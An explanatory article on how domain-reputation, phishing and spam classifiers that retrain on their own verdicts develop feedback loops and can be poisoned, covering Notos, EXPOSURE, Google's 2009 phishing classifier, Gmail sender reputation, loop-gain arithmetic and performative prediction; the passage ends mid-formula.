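# Poisoning of reputation and domain-classification systems that retrain on their own outputs

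## What are reputation and domain-classification systems, and why do they retrain?

A reputation system gives an internet domain, mail sender or other entity a trust score based on its past behaviour and its connections. A domain-classification system assigns domains or pages to classes such as phishing, malware, news or benign. Mail providers use the results to reject spam, company networks to block dangerous sites, schools to filter content, and advertisers to decide where to place adverts.

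Most of these systems use machine learning. An operator trains a model on examples labeled with answers assumed to be correct, then uses it to score or classify new cases. Because the internet changes quickly, operators repeatedly retrain the model on fresh data. Some labels in that data come from earlier models' verdicts, and outsiders can influence some of the rest. A wrong verdict can therefore help train the next model, which gives anyone who profits from wrong verdicts a reason to cause them.

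### From registration to verdict

When someone registers a new domain, the first steps are the same whether it is for a bakery or a copy of a bank's login page. The registry that runs the domain's ending, such as .com, adds the name to its zone file, the master list of names under that ending. The owner then points the name at a server by publishing a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numerical IP addresses that computers use.

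When the first visitor types the name, the visitor's computer sends it to a recursive resolver, a server that an internet provider often runs. The resolver works down a hierarchy, querying the root servers, then the servers for .com, then the domain's authoritative server, which returns the address. The answer includes a "time to live", which is how long the resolver may reuse the address before querying again.

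A sensor at the resolver can copy every answer into a passive DNS database, a history of which names have pointed to which addresses. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2010), in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS*, gathered 27.4 million distinct name-and-address pairs this way in 68 days. *A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (2018) lists as the first benefit that DNS data makes up only a small fraction of network traffic, so collecting it takes few resources for what it yields. The observer also never contacts the domain, so its owner can't notice the collection. An operator can instead make active lookups, querying names from zone files and public lists, but Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, point out that this misses names that appear in no public source.

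By Monday afternoon a reputation system has some data about the domain, which it reduces to features, the measurements that the model takes as input. Typical features are the domain's age, where its servers are and who hosts them, which other domains have used the same addresses (its neighbours), and how popular it is. A domain a few hours old has hardly any record, so the model relies heavily on its neighbours. Addresses that phishing pages used last month strongly suggest that the new site is malicious too, but if the addresses have no record either, the model has very little evidence.

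The model turns the features into a score, and the operator picks a threshold at which the score becomes a verdict. The verdict may be published in a blocklist, a list of domains or addresses judged harmful. Mail servers consult many blocklists through DNS. The receiving server attaches the sender's domain or address to the blocklist's name and looks up the result. An address in reply means "listed", and a "no such name" error means "not listed". *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found 307,244 mail domains whose rejection notices mentioned such a blocklist, a lower bound because some servers reject mail without naming the list. Over 90% of these domains used the provider Spamhaus, so one provider's mistake can affect mail at many domains.

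### How the main designs work

Notos, the system that Antonakakis and colleagues built, is a statistical classifier. It starts from 41 measurements:

- Eighteen describe the network: how many addresses the domain and its relatives have used, in how many countries, under how many operators.
- Seventeen describe the names that have shared those networks. Names from one spam campaign often look random, while a company's names tend to resemble each other.
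- Six count direct evidence, such as the number of malware samples that contacted the domain and the number of its addresses on blocklists.

Notos then condenses the network and name measurements. Five small classifiers estimate how closely the domain's network resembles known kinds of network, such as those of very popular sites or content delivery networks (groups of servers that deliver large websites from many places). A clustering step finds the most similar domains with known labels and summarises them in another five numbers. The five estimates, these five numbers and the six evidence counts are the sixteen inputs to a final decision-tree model, which outputs *f*, the estimated probability that the domain is malicious. The reputation score is 1 − *f*, so a score near 0 is bad and a score near 1 is good.

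The researchers took their labels from outside sources. For harmful examples, they used public blocklists and the domains that malware contacted when they ran it in a controlled environment. For benign examples, they used a popularity list, which ranks domains by measured use. They took the top 500 sites from Alexa, a ranking service that has since closed. They also removed any top-500 domain from the malware-contact data, so popularity overrode evidence of malware contact.

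With the threshold at 0.5, Notos caught 96.8% of the harmful records and wrongly flagged 0.38% of the benign ones. Those figures depend heavily on using the world's 500 most popular sites as the benign examples. When Antonakakis and colleagues widened the benign set to the top 100,000, detection fell to 80.6% and false alarms rose to 0.6%. They suspected that the larger list was the cause, because about 5% of its domains had at some point appeared on a blocklist.

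In a second test, Notos gave low scores to 10,294 domains in one day's traffic, and 77.6% of them appeared on public blocklists within 60 days. Nearly all of these domains had scored 0.15 or less, and none of the others had, so an operator could lower the threshold to 0.15 and expect few false alarms. This is good evidence that Notos flagged domains before the blocklists did, but weaker evidence that it was right, because the blocklists used to confirm its results also supplied training labels and some of the features.

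EXPOSURE (Bilge, Kirda and colleagues, 2011), another statistical classifier, depends less on a domain's links to malicious infrastructure. Most of its 15 features describe how a domain behaves, such as whether requests for it rise and collapse within days, how often its time-to-live value changes, how many countries its addresses span, and what share of its name is digits. It was designed to catch domains that use new addresses each time, about which Notos has the least information. In a two-week trial at an internet provider with 30,000 clients, EXPOSURE flagged more than 3,000 malicious domains that were absent from its training set.

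Graph methods judge a domain mainly by its neighbours. Galloway and colleagues describe a design by Khalil and colleagues in which each domain is a point and a line joins any two domains that have resolved to the same address. The line is heavier when they share more addresses. The operator labels the domains whose status is known, and the verdict on an unknown domain depends on the nearest labelled ones. A related technique, belief propagation, passes estimates along the lines repeatedly, so that suspicion or trust reaches domains several steps away. The Monday domain would inherit a reputation from the first server it shared with other domains.

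Content-category services classify sites more broadly, by what they are about. Many read the page itself, as Google's phishing classifier does. In *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits*, Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues (2020) studied 13 such services and tested them with an equivalent of the Monday domain, a newly registered name with a blog on it. Three services visited and categorised the site as soon as the researchers asked. One had already visited unprompted, probably after seeing the name in the zone file. Requests to change a category took days, which suggests that a person reviewed them.

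The services differed widely in coverage, and their labels agreed little. Across 4.4 million domains, McAfee and FortiGuard had a label for about 94%, OpenDNS (which relies on volunteers) for 15%, and Alexa for about 0.5%. Vallina and colleagues compared the labels using normalised mutual information, which is 1 when one service's label fully determines the other's and 0 when it gives no information about it. For pairs of services with the largest coverage, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.53, and the highest-scoring pair partly shared a data source.

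Two services can label the same site differently and both be right, because one may label it by its content and the other by its danger. Agreement also depends on the category. Five services recognised at least 88% of a vetted set of pornography and gambling sites, but none correctly labelled much more than 15% of known advertising and tracking domains. When the researchers labelled 200 sites by hand, using OpenDNS's own definitions, two labellers still disagreed on 35.5% of them. Many categories have no single correct set of labels for a model to learn, and an operator who uses another service's labels also adopts its way of classifying sites.

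### Error rates and the base rate

For a detector of harmful domains, a false positive is a harmless domain that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful domain that it misses. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful domains it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless domains it flags. Precision, the share of flagged domains that are actually harmful, matters most to someone who will reuse the verdicts. It also depends on how common harmful domains are, so it can't be calculated from the other two rates alone.

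Take 10,000 pages of which 1%, or 100, are phishing. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of them. A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it applies to the 9,900 harmless pages and so produces about 10 false alarms. Of roughly 100 flagged pages, 90 are phishing, and precision is about 90%. In general, with a share *p* of harmful pages, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

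The same arithmetic on the published Notos rates shows how quickly precision falls as harm gets rarer.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 10% are harmful | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| Notos, top-500 benign list | 96.8% | 0.38% | 97% | 72% | 20% |
| Notos, top-100,000 benign list | 80.6% | 0.6% | 94% | 58% | 12% |

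An operator can raise precision by setting a stricter threshold, but will then miss more harm. Bayer, Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Domain Name Classification*, put new registrations at 200,000 a day or more, so even a 0.1% false positive rate would flag nearly 200 harmless new domains daily. If flagged pages go straight into the next training set as phishing examples, about one in ten of those labels is wrong in the 1% case, even before an attacker interferes.

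### Why a fixed model decays

A good model that is never retrained gets worse through concept drift, a change over time in the data or in what distinguishes the classes. Part of the drift is turnover in the domains themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues cite the Conficker.C worm, which generated 50,000 possible domain names every day and picked among them at random to reach its controllers, so a model that had memorised last week's names would be useless against it. The meaning of a feature can also shift. Rapidly changing addresses once looked like a sign of crime, but content delivery networks change theirs too. Using network measurements alone, Notos put some malware domains in the same cluster as those of Akamai, one of the largest such networks. Attackers also cause drift deliberately by changing whatever gets them caught.

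It is harder to determine how fast a frozen model decays. The forward-looking Notos test used traffic from the day after the training data ended, so it shows how a fresh model performs. Bilge and colleagues used experiments to choose a seven-day initial training period for EXPOSURE, then retrained it every day to keep up with new malware.

In each retraining round, the operator collects recent data, labels it, fits a new model and puts that model into service. In EXPOSURE, one component records DNS traffic, another fetches the latest lists of known good and bad domains, and the system combines the two to make the training set. If the Monday domain has landed on a blocklist by the next round, it becomes a malicious example. If it has climbed a popularity list, it may become a benign one. If neither has happened, it gets no label, but it still has some influence because, as Galloway and colleagues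 explain, features draw on all the domains that have shared an address, including those outside the training set. The DNS database also keeps growing between rounds, so a domain's features, and therefore its score, can change while the model stays the same.

### Poisoning, evasion and sabotage

Retraining keeps the model current but also exposes it to poisoning, in which an attacker influences the training data so that the next model makes errors the attacker wants. A successful poisoning attack can make that model fail repeatedly, whereas evasion gets one harmful item past the current model and must succeed again with every new domain.

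The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in November 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft arranges attacks by type of learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, so the previous edition fits domain classifiers better. That edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion and targeted poisoning as integrity violations, and general data poisoning as an availability violation. An integrity violation makes the model give incorrect output, while availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which is more damaging but easier to notice.

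For a blocklist, the direction of the error matters as much as the timing. Some attackers want something harmful to be classified as harmless. Others want to sabotage a harmless entity, perhaps a competitor's shop or a newspaper, by getting it classified as harmful. The shop's owner experiences this as an outage, but in NIST's terms it is an integrity violation, because the model still runs but gives a wrong answer. An attacker can pursue either aim through the features of a single domain or through the training data.

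Classifying attacks by life-cycle stage works best when training ends before deployment begins. In a system that retrains daily, the traffic the model classifies today becomes training data tomorrow. Galloway and colleagues, whose experiments concern evasion of DNS reputation systems, note that their attacks "may also poison subsequent model updates", though they did not explore this effect in depth. A phishing domain that passes as benign on Monday and enters Tuesday's training set with that label has both evaded the model and poisoned its training data.

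## How does a classifier come to train on its own verdicts?

The most direct way is for an operator to label the training data using its own blocklist. Google did this with a phishing classifier that it switched on in November 2008. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes every step of the loop and gives numbers for most of them, though Google may label its data differently today.

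### Google's phishing classifier

The classifier maintained the list of phishing pages that Firefox, Chrome and Safari used to warn their users. Each day it received about five million URLs from Gmail's spam and about a thousand from user reports. It dropped any URL on a hand-made list of 2,778 busy, safe sites, fetched many of the remaining pages and recorded features of each one, such as words in the URL, the network and country of the host, and whether the page had a password field. A logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability, then gave each page a score between 0 and 1. Pages that scored above 0.5 normally went onto the blocklist without human review.

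Every day, Google trained a new model on about ten million of these pages, collected over the previous three months. Nobody could label that many pages by hand, so Google took the labels from its own blocklist, counting pages on the list as phishing and all others as harmless. Nearly all of these labels were pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and the operator then uses in training as if they were true.

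Google had good reasons to let its classifier train on its own verdicts. Most phishing pages disappeared within a day. PhishTank, where volunteers check reported pages, took a median of more than ten hours to verify a page in March 2009 and more than fifty hours in June. Google's classifier took a median of 76 seconds. In the first half of 2009 it listed 165,382 phishing pages, while PhishTank confirmed 47,203.

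Whittaker and colleagues also had reason to expect imperfect labels to work. Many phishing pages missing from the list resembled pages on it, so a model fitted to the list could catch them too. This works well when the labelling mistakes are scattered, because they mostly cancel out. But if every page of a certain kind has the wrong label, the model will learn that mistake as it would any other consistent pattern.

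### Following two errors round the loop

Suppose a phishing page is made from a new kit, a ready-made set of files that criminals reuse on many sites. The page has few of the features that the current model weights heavily, so it scores 0.3 and stays off the list. At the next retraining round it enters the training set labeled as harmless, and it can stay there for up to about three months of daily retraining. One page among ten million has almost no effect, but other pages from the same kit get similar scores and are also labeled as harmless. The new model may then give the kit's features lower weights, and the next copy might score 0.2.

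A victim's report could break this loop, because a reviewer would then add the page to the blocklist, and Google updated its training labels whenever it found errors in the list. Pages that reached more people were more likely to be reported. Google also merged blocklisted URLs from the same attack into broader patterns, which could cover pages the classifier had missed.

A small credit union might have a harmless login page with "signin" in its hostname. In Google's 2009 data, 148 of the 151 pages with that word in the hostname were on the blocklist, so a model fitted to the list is likely to treat the word as strong evidence of phishing. If the page scores 0.6, browsers start warning people away from it, and it enters the training set as phishing. This strengthens the association and raises the scores of other small lenders' login pages. Here too, correcting the error takes a report from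 the credit union or one of its customers.

Most of the corrections that Whittaker and colleagues saw in their evaluation data added phishing pages that the list had missed. This doesn't show that missed pages were more likely to be corrected, because there may have been many more of them. Reports might still fix a problem like the credit union's sooner, since its owner is losing visitors, while a phishing victim may never find out what happened.

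### The safeguards and their limits

Whittaker and colleagues warned that labelling from the published list "introduces the risk of feedback loops", in which an error on the list enters a model that then adds more entries to it. Their main protection was to have people review the phishing pages that users submitted and the mistakes that users reported, which made up less than 1% of the input. These cases were far from a random sample because reviewers looked where somebody already suspected a problem, so an error that nobody noticed kept its label.

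Google also required a person to approve the listing if the classifier flagged a page with a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. This review prevents the false alarms that would affect the most people. It doesn't help the credit union, whose page has too low a PageRank to qualify, and it doesn't catch phishing pages that score below 0.5.

To stop any one site from dominating the training data, Google also admitted at most 150 URLs per domain per week. A campaign that used many domains could still fill much of the training set. Between 16 April and 14 July 2009, the set contained 103,684 phishing URLs, and about 51,000 of them (49%) were copies of a single fake bank page spread over hundreds of domains. Under the cap, 340 domains could supply that many in one week. Whittaker and colleagues suspected that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,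 was hosting the pages and constantly changing domains.

The labels in this case were right because the pages really were phishing. But the campaign shows how much of a model's evidence about phishing can come from one operator. Every page in it had "customerservice" in the URL's path, and in the full training set that word appeared in 54,749 phishing URLs and only 349 harmless ones. The word would have counted against a real bank that used it in a URL.

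Whittaker and colleagues also considered deliberate poisoning, in which phishers would publish harmless pages with some of the attributes of phishing to make later models more lenient. They thought a campaign large enough to matter would cost too much to be worthwhile. That may be right, but they did not estimate the cost, and the fake bank pages show that at least one criminal operation could already produce enough pages.

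### Why the release test could pass a bad model

Before releasing a new model, Google divided the three months of data into five periods of almost three weeks each and trained five extra models, each on all the data except one period. It then tested each model on the period it hadn't trained on. Phishing attacks rarely last more than a few days, so almost every attack was new to one of the five models. Google released the candidate model, which it had trained on all the data, only if precision and recall both averaged above 90% across the five tests. The results from the most recent period and the candidate's own results on the full training set also had to meet that threshold.

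This is a careful way to measure whether a model generalises to new attacks, but the test labels came from the same blocklist as the training labels. Suppose the test data contains 1,000 phishing pages that are on the list and 300 from the new kit that aren't. One model catches 950 of the listed pages and none from the kit, with 20 false alarms. A second model does equally well on the listed and harmless pages and also catches all 300 pages from the kit. The test counts those 300 catches as false alarms because the pages aren't on the list.

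| Model | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the new kit | 98% | 95% | 98% | 73% |
| Catches the new kit | 75% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Under Google's rule, the model that misses the kit goes live and the better model fails.

Google's own results show a mild version of this effect. In the five-period test, precision was 97.5% and recall 95.0%. Whittaker and colleagues then tested the candidate classifier on pages from the first half of August 2009, using the blocklist as it stood on 24 August, after ten more days of corrections. Precision rose to 99.0% and recall fell to 91.9%, so the classifier appeared to miss about 8% of phishing pages rather than 5%. They attributed the difference to better labels, because some apparent false alarms turned out to be phishing, as did some pages the model had seemed right to pass. The August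 pages were also newer than the training data, so better labels may not explain the whole difference. The corrected list also still contained any errors that nobody had found by then.

### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the long-term difficulty of maintaining machine-learning systems, distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world, and they may belong to unrelated organisations. In one of its examples, two investment companies each run a stock-market model, and a bug in one model can change how the other bids and buys.

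The phishing classifier had an unusually tight direct loop, because the model supplied the labels as well as influencing the data. Its engineers knew about the loop, so they could plan for it. Sculley and colleagues consider hidden loops harder to deal with, and add that any loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as it may when an operator rarely updates its models.

### When one model's score becomes another's feature

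One of the phishing classifier's features was itself the output of another system, the score that Gmail gave to domains that send mail. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Gmail calculated it. Gmail first authenticated the sending domain with SPF and DomainKeys, two standards for checking that a message really comes from the domain it names. Without that step, a spammer could damage a company's reputation by forging its address. Gmail then computed a score from 0 to 100, which Whittaker and colleagues summarise as roughly the percentage of a domain's mail that isn't spam. As an approximation,

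reputation ≈ 100 × *N* / (*N* + *S*)

where *N* is the number of the domain's messages that Gmail counted as legitimate and *S* is the number that it counted as spam.

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail identified spam through automatic classification and through users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The counts behind a domain's score therefore included the filter's earlier verdicts, and the score helped to decide the next verdict, which created a loop. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of Taylor's paper, gives example thresholds of 5% and 80%. With these thresholds, mail from a domain scoring below 5% was spam, mail from a domain scoring above 80% was legitimate, and everything between went to a statistical filter.

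Suppose a new newsletter sends 1,000 messages, and the statistical filter wrongly puts all of them in spam folders. Twenty readers find their copies and click "Not Spam". The newsletter's score is now about 2%, so its next 1,000 messages go to spam because of who sent them, whatever they contain. If another twenty readers click "Not Spam", the score stays at 2%.

The phishing classifier took in such errors along with the score. Whittaker and colleagues used the score because domains that send a lot of legitimate mail are less likely to host phishing. As a result, a domain that Gmail had misjudged would also look more suspicious as a website. Gmail's verdicts also determined most of what the phishing classifier examined. Of the 446 million URLs it received in three months, all but about 58,000 came from Gmail's spam. If Gmail delivered a phishing message to the inbox, the classifier might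 never receive the link unless a user reported it.

Correcting the upstream score can also cause trouble. Sculley and colleagues point out that a model that uses a miscalibrated signal has probably adapted to the miscalibration, so an unannounced fix can suddenly change the model's results.

Newer systems also build scores from past verdicts. Stalwart, a mail server, keeps past spam scores for a sender's IP address, network, domain and email address, and uses them to adjust the score of each new message. How long an error lasts in such a design depends partly on whether the system stores the score from before or after the adjustment. If it stores the adjusted score, an old mistake counts again every time the sender writes. Gmail still uses clicks from users. In an undated description of its filters, Google calls user feedback "key" and adds that "our filters learn from user actions", but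 it does not say there how many other labels come from the filters' own verdicts.

A verdict on one domain can also affect how others are scored. Infoblox, a DNS security company, describes a simple reputation score for a top-level domain such as .com: the number of malicious domains under it divided by the number of all domains observed under it. Each domain wrongly judged malicious therefore counts slightly against every other domain with the same ending. The effect is usually tiny, and Infoblox notes that most such scores are so close to zero that they are hard to tell apart.

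A patent application, *Reputation Clusters for Uniform Resource Locators* (2022), describes a much stronger version. The system groups newly registered domains with similar names, and if a large enough share of the rated domains in a group are bad, it gives the unrated ones a bad reputation too. If those inherited ratings count as evidence the next time the system groups domains, a few early mistakes could give a whole group of similarly named domains a bad reputation. The application doesn't establish that anyone uses this design.

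### Labels that vendors copy from each other

An operator that never trains directly on its own verdicts can still receive them through another service's data, because many services build their verdicts partly from other services' lists. Robtex's *Domain Reputation Check*, for example, combines blocklists and threat databases with three rankings of popular domains.

Suppose service A wrongly lists a bakery's domain and service B imports A's list. If A treats B's listing as evidence, A's mistake now has what looks like independent confirmation. A may later remove the entry, then add it again because B still lists the domain. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its operator's knowledge, and warn that they can create hidden loops. They suggest restricting access to the output. A company can do this internally, but the publisher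 of a public blocklist wants as many people as possible to use it.

Copying also makes agreement between services less informative. *Towards Sender Accountability on Email Infrastructure Using Sender Identity and Reputation Management* (Singaraju, 2009) describes a system that let organisations pool their experience of mail senders. Each organisation reported what its users or its existing spam filter had decided, and a central authority combined the reports into a global score. Pooling helps small organisations because they see fewer senders. In one year of operation, a small participant gathered reputations for about 105,000 IP addresses, while an email provider gathered them for 12 million. But if ten participants run the same spam filter, their reports amount to closer to one independent opinion than ten.

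Singaraju also saw that a single global score hides the views of participants who disagree with it. A spammer could keep a good score by sending legitimate mail to the most reputable participants and spam to the rest. The organisations that received the spam would label it correctly, but the pooled score would override their labels.

Outsiders can't easily tell how common this copying is, because two blocklists may overlap either when one copied the other or when both found the same malicious domain. The clearest hints come from shared suppliers. In the comparison by Vallina and colleagues, for example, the two content-category services that agreed most had a supplier in common. There is more direct evidence of copying among antivirus vendors.

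### Outcomes that blocking hides

Blocking something also removes much of the evidence about whether the block was right. Recipients can report spam that a filter delivers to the inbox, but they will find a legitimate message in the spam folder only if they look there. If the server rejects the message outright, the recipient has no copy to find.

Taylor's defence of Gmail's low reputation scores depended on users checking their spam folders. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor's argument that domains with a reputation near zero must really be spammy, because users who disagreed would unmark the messages and the score would rise. But Taylor and colleagues later reported that a large number of users hardly ever look in their spam folders. A real spammer would therefore score near zero, but so would a newsletter wrongly marked as spam if few of its readers checked.

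A lack of complaints about delivered mail is ambiguous too. Taylor and colleagues consider a new kind of spam that fewer than half of its recipients report. If Gmail treated every unreported inbox message as legitimate, most copies would enter the training data as good mail. Many people rarely or never click the buttons, including those who read their mail in a separate program. Gmail used several heuristics to choose training messages and reduce the problem, but Taylor and colleagues don't describe them. Spam sent from Gmail accounts to other providers was even harder to label, because Gmail didn't always learn how the message was finally classified.

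A wrong verdict on a website can also affect other companies' training data. When browsers warn people away from the credit union's login page, fewer customers reach it, so fewer can tell Google that the page is genuine. If enough of them stay away, the site may also fall in popularity lists, and a second company that takes its benign examples from those lists may no longer include it. Google's mistake would then affect the second company's training data by changing customers' behaviour, even though neither company copied the other's labels.

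Missing outcomes also distort an operator's estimate of its own accuracy. Whittaker and colleagues expected errors in the blocklist to have little effect on their analysis of features, because users had reported relatively few misclassifications. Taylor and colleagues inferred high precision from how rarely people felt the need to check their spam folders. Both inferences may be correct, since people do stop checking a folder that never contains anything they want. But people who have stopped checking won't report mistakes, so the number of complaints would stay low even if the filter got worse. An operator could get a better estimate by releasing a small random sample of blocked items and observing what happens, though this would let some real spam and phishing through.

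## When does an error in the loop fade, and when does it grow?

Whether an error fades or grows depends mainly on the loop gain, the number of wrong labels in the next round that each wrong label in this round causes. If 100 mislabelled pages in this week's training data lead the next model to mislabel 50, the gain is 0.5 and the error fades. If they lead the next model to mislabel 110, the gain is 1.1 and the error grows, even if no attacker adds anything.

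### A simple model of the loop

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let *e* be the share of training labels that are wrong, *g* the loop gain, and *p* the share of labels that an attacker or some new mistake makes wrong in each round. (In the precision formula earlier, *p* had a different meaning.) If every round starts with fresh data, then

*e*(next) = *g* × *e* + *p*

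If *g* = 0.5, *p* = 1% and the labels start clean, 1% of them are wrong after one round. After two rounds the error is 1.5%, which is half of the old 1% plus a new 1%, and after three it is 1.75%. It levels off at 2%, where each round removes as many wrong labels as it adds. For any *g* below 1, the error levels off at *p*/(1 − *g*).

| Loop gain | Error settles at (with *p* = 1%) | Rounds for the error to halve once *p* drops to zero |
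|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 13.5 |
| 1 or more | never settles | never halves |

A gain close to 1 therefore makes the same attack do more damage and makes the damage last longer. At a gain of 0.9, the error takes about a week to halve after the attack ends if the operator retrains daily, and more than half a year if the operator retrains monthly.

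At a gain of exactly 1, the error rises by one percentage point per round and stays where it is when the attack stops. At 1.1, it reaches 16% after ten rounds and 57% after twenty. The equation puts it above 100% in the 26th round, which is impossible, so actual growth must slow as fewer correct labels remain. The attacker can stop much earlier, because at this gain a 1% error doubles about every seven rounds even without further poisoning.

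Now suppose that reviewers find and remove a share *a* of the wrong labels before each round of training:

*e*(next) = (1 − *a*)(*g* × *e* + *p*)

Review that catches a fraction *a* of the wrong labels multiplies the gain by 1 − *a*. With *g* = 1.1, catching a little over 9% of them is enough to stop runaway growth. Catching 10% lowers the gain to 0.99, but the error still settles at 90%. Catching 20% lowers the gain to 0.88 and the error settles near 6.7%, while at 30% it settles at 3%.

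Here *a* is the share of wrong labels that review catches, which can be very different from the share of all labels that people check. Checking a random 1% of labels catches about 1% of the wrong ones. Reviewers who follow up complaints can catch a much larger share with the same effort, but they miss any error that nobody has complained about.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the clustering of real errors, which *e* can hide because it is an average. Suppose that 99% of pages have a gain of 0.5 and the other 1% come from a new phishing kit with a gain of 1.1. The model could end up wrong about every page from the kit while the overall error stayed at about 3%, so an operator who watched only the average would think the system was stable.

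The gain can also rise as a mistake becomes more common, because scattered mistakes mostly cancel out in training and consistent ones don't. When it does, the system recovers from small errors but not from larger ones. The newsletter stuck in Gmail's spam folders faced a similar threshold. Its mail would have gone back to the statistical filter only if enough "Not Spam" clicks had lifted its score past 5%.

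The model assumes that each round starts with fresh data, which is true of few systems. Google's phishing classifier kept three months of pages and replaced roughly a ninetieth of them each day, so errors would have built up and faded over weeks or months. The model also has no deliberate feedback delay, and it keeps *p* fixed, though an attacker might start with very little poison and gradually add more.

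An operator could estimate the gain by training two models on the same data, with some labels flipped in one copy, and counting how many extra wrong labels the model trained on that copy would pass to the next round. Whittaker and colleagues did not publish this figure for Google's classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its gain was above or below 1.

### A condition for retraining to settle

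*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result about when repeated retraining converges. It studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One of their examples leads to the same equation as the loop model. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the chance of a certain outcome is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. Here μ is the link between feature and outcome that would exist without any model, θ is the link that the current model predicts, and ε is how strongly that prediction shifts the outcome. Fitting a new model to the resulting data gives

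θ(next) = ε × θ + μ

so ε acts as the loop gain, and retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, it settles at about 0.143. The model then predicts a link 43% stronger than the one that would exist without it, and all the data it collects confirm the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model.

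For models with many parameters, θ stands for the whole list of them, and the condition involves three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models lie a distance *d* apart, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε*d*. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to shift one distribution to turn it into the other.
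- β, the smoothness, limits how sharply the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A steep-sided bowl has one clear lowest point, and a small change in the data moves that point only slightly.

Under the theorem, one retraining round leaves any two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If that ratio is below 1 (equivalently, ε < γ/β), retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on a kind of loop gain, with errors measured as distance from the stable model. The theorem guarantees that a model will be a hundred times closer to the stable one after 10 rounds if the ratio is 0.5, and after 47 rounds if it is 0.9.

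Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and always 1 when it predicts less, so the retrained model jumps between 1 and 0 forever. A spam campaign could cause a similar swing if it paused whenever the filter became strict and resumed whenever it relaxed. In another example, the loss has no upward curve, and the model swings between two extremes however weak the feedback is.

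Breaking the condition doesn't guarantee failure, but it makes the theory much less useful. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that with strong feedback, or without strong convexity, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally hard to find. It therefore studies mixtures of models that are stable on average.

A reputation system fits these assumptions only loosely. Logistic regression can meet the convexity condition if the operator adds a penalty for large weights, but decision trees like the one in Notos can't. The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, which rules out ordinary concept drift and attackers who change tactics independently of the model.

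A stable model can still be badly wrong. If an operator takes every label from the current model and trains a successor that fits those labels perfectly, the successor is identical to its predecessor. Every model is then stable, the gain is exactly 1, and every error is permanent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under somewhat different conditions, stable models lie close to the best achievable one, but they judge "best" by the recorded outcomes. Unlike a bank's record of a default, which describes something that happened, a blocklist's record of a phishing page may be only the last model's guess.

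*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining would take infinitely many rounds to reach the stable point exactly, so in practice one stops when the updates become small enough. An operator monitoring the loop can conclude from small updates that it has settled, but not that its outputs are correct.

### When the model chooses where to look

A loop can also run away when every label is correct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. Its simplest case has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B, represented by red and black balls in an urn. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

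Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A sensible split would send the officer to B on about 52% of days. Ensign and colleagues proved that under the urn model, the officer instead ends up going to B practically every day. B's slightly higher rate adds balls faster, and the extra balls lead to more visits, which add more balls. If the two rates are equal, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

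The same could happen to a scanner that checks domains at two hosting companies, where 10% of the first company's domains are malicious and 11% of the second's. If the scanner picked each new domain from the two companies in proportion to past detections at each, it would eventually check almost only the second company's domains. The blocklist would then make that company seem far worse than the first, even though every entry was correct. Google's phishing classifier had a milder form of the problem, since nearly all the pages it received came from mail that Gmail had already marked as spam.

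Reports from residents weaken the effect because they come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. Let *w* be the weight that the system gives to reports and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the officer's own discoveries. If reports match the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A's long-run share of visits as

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

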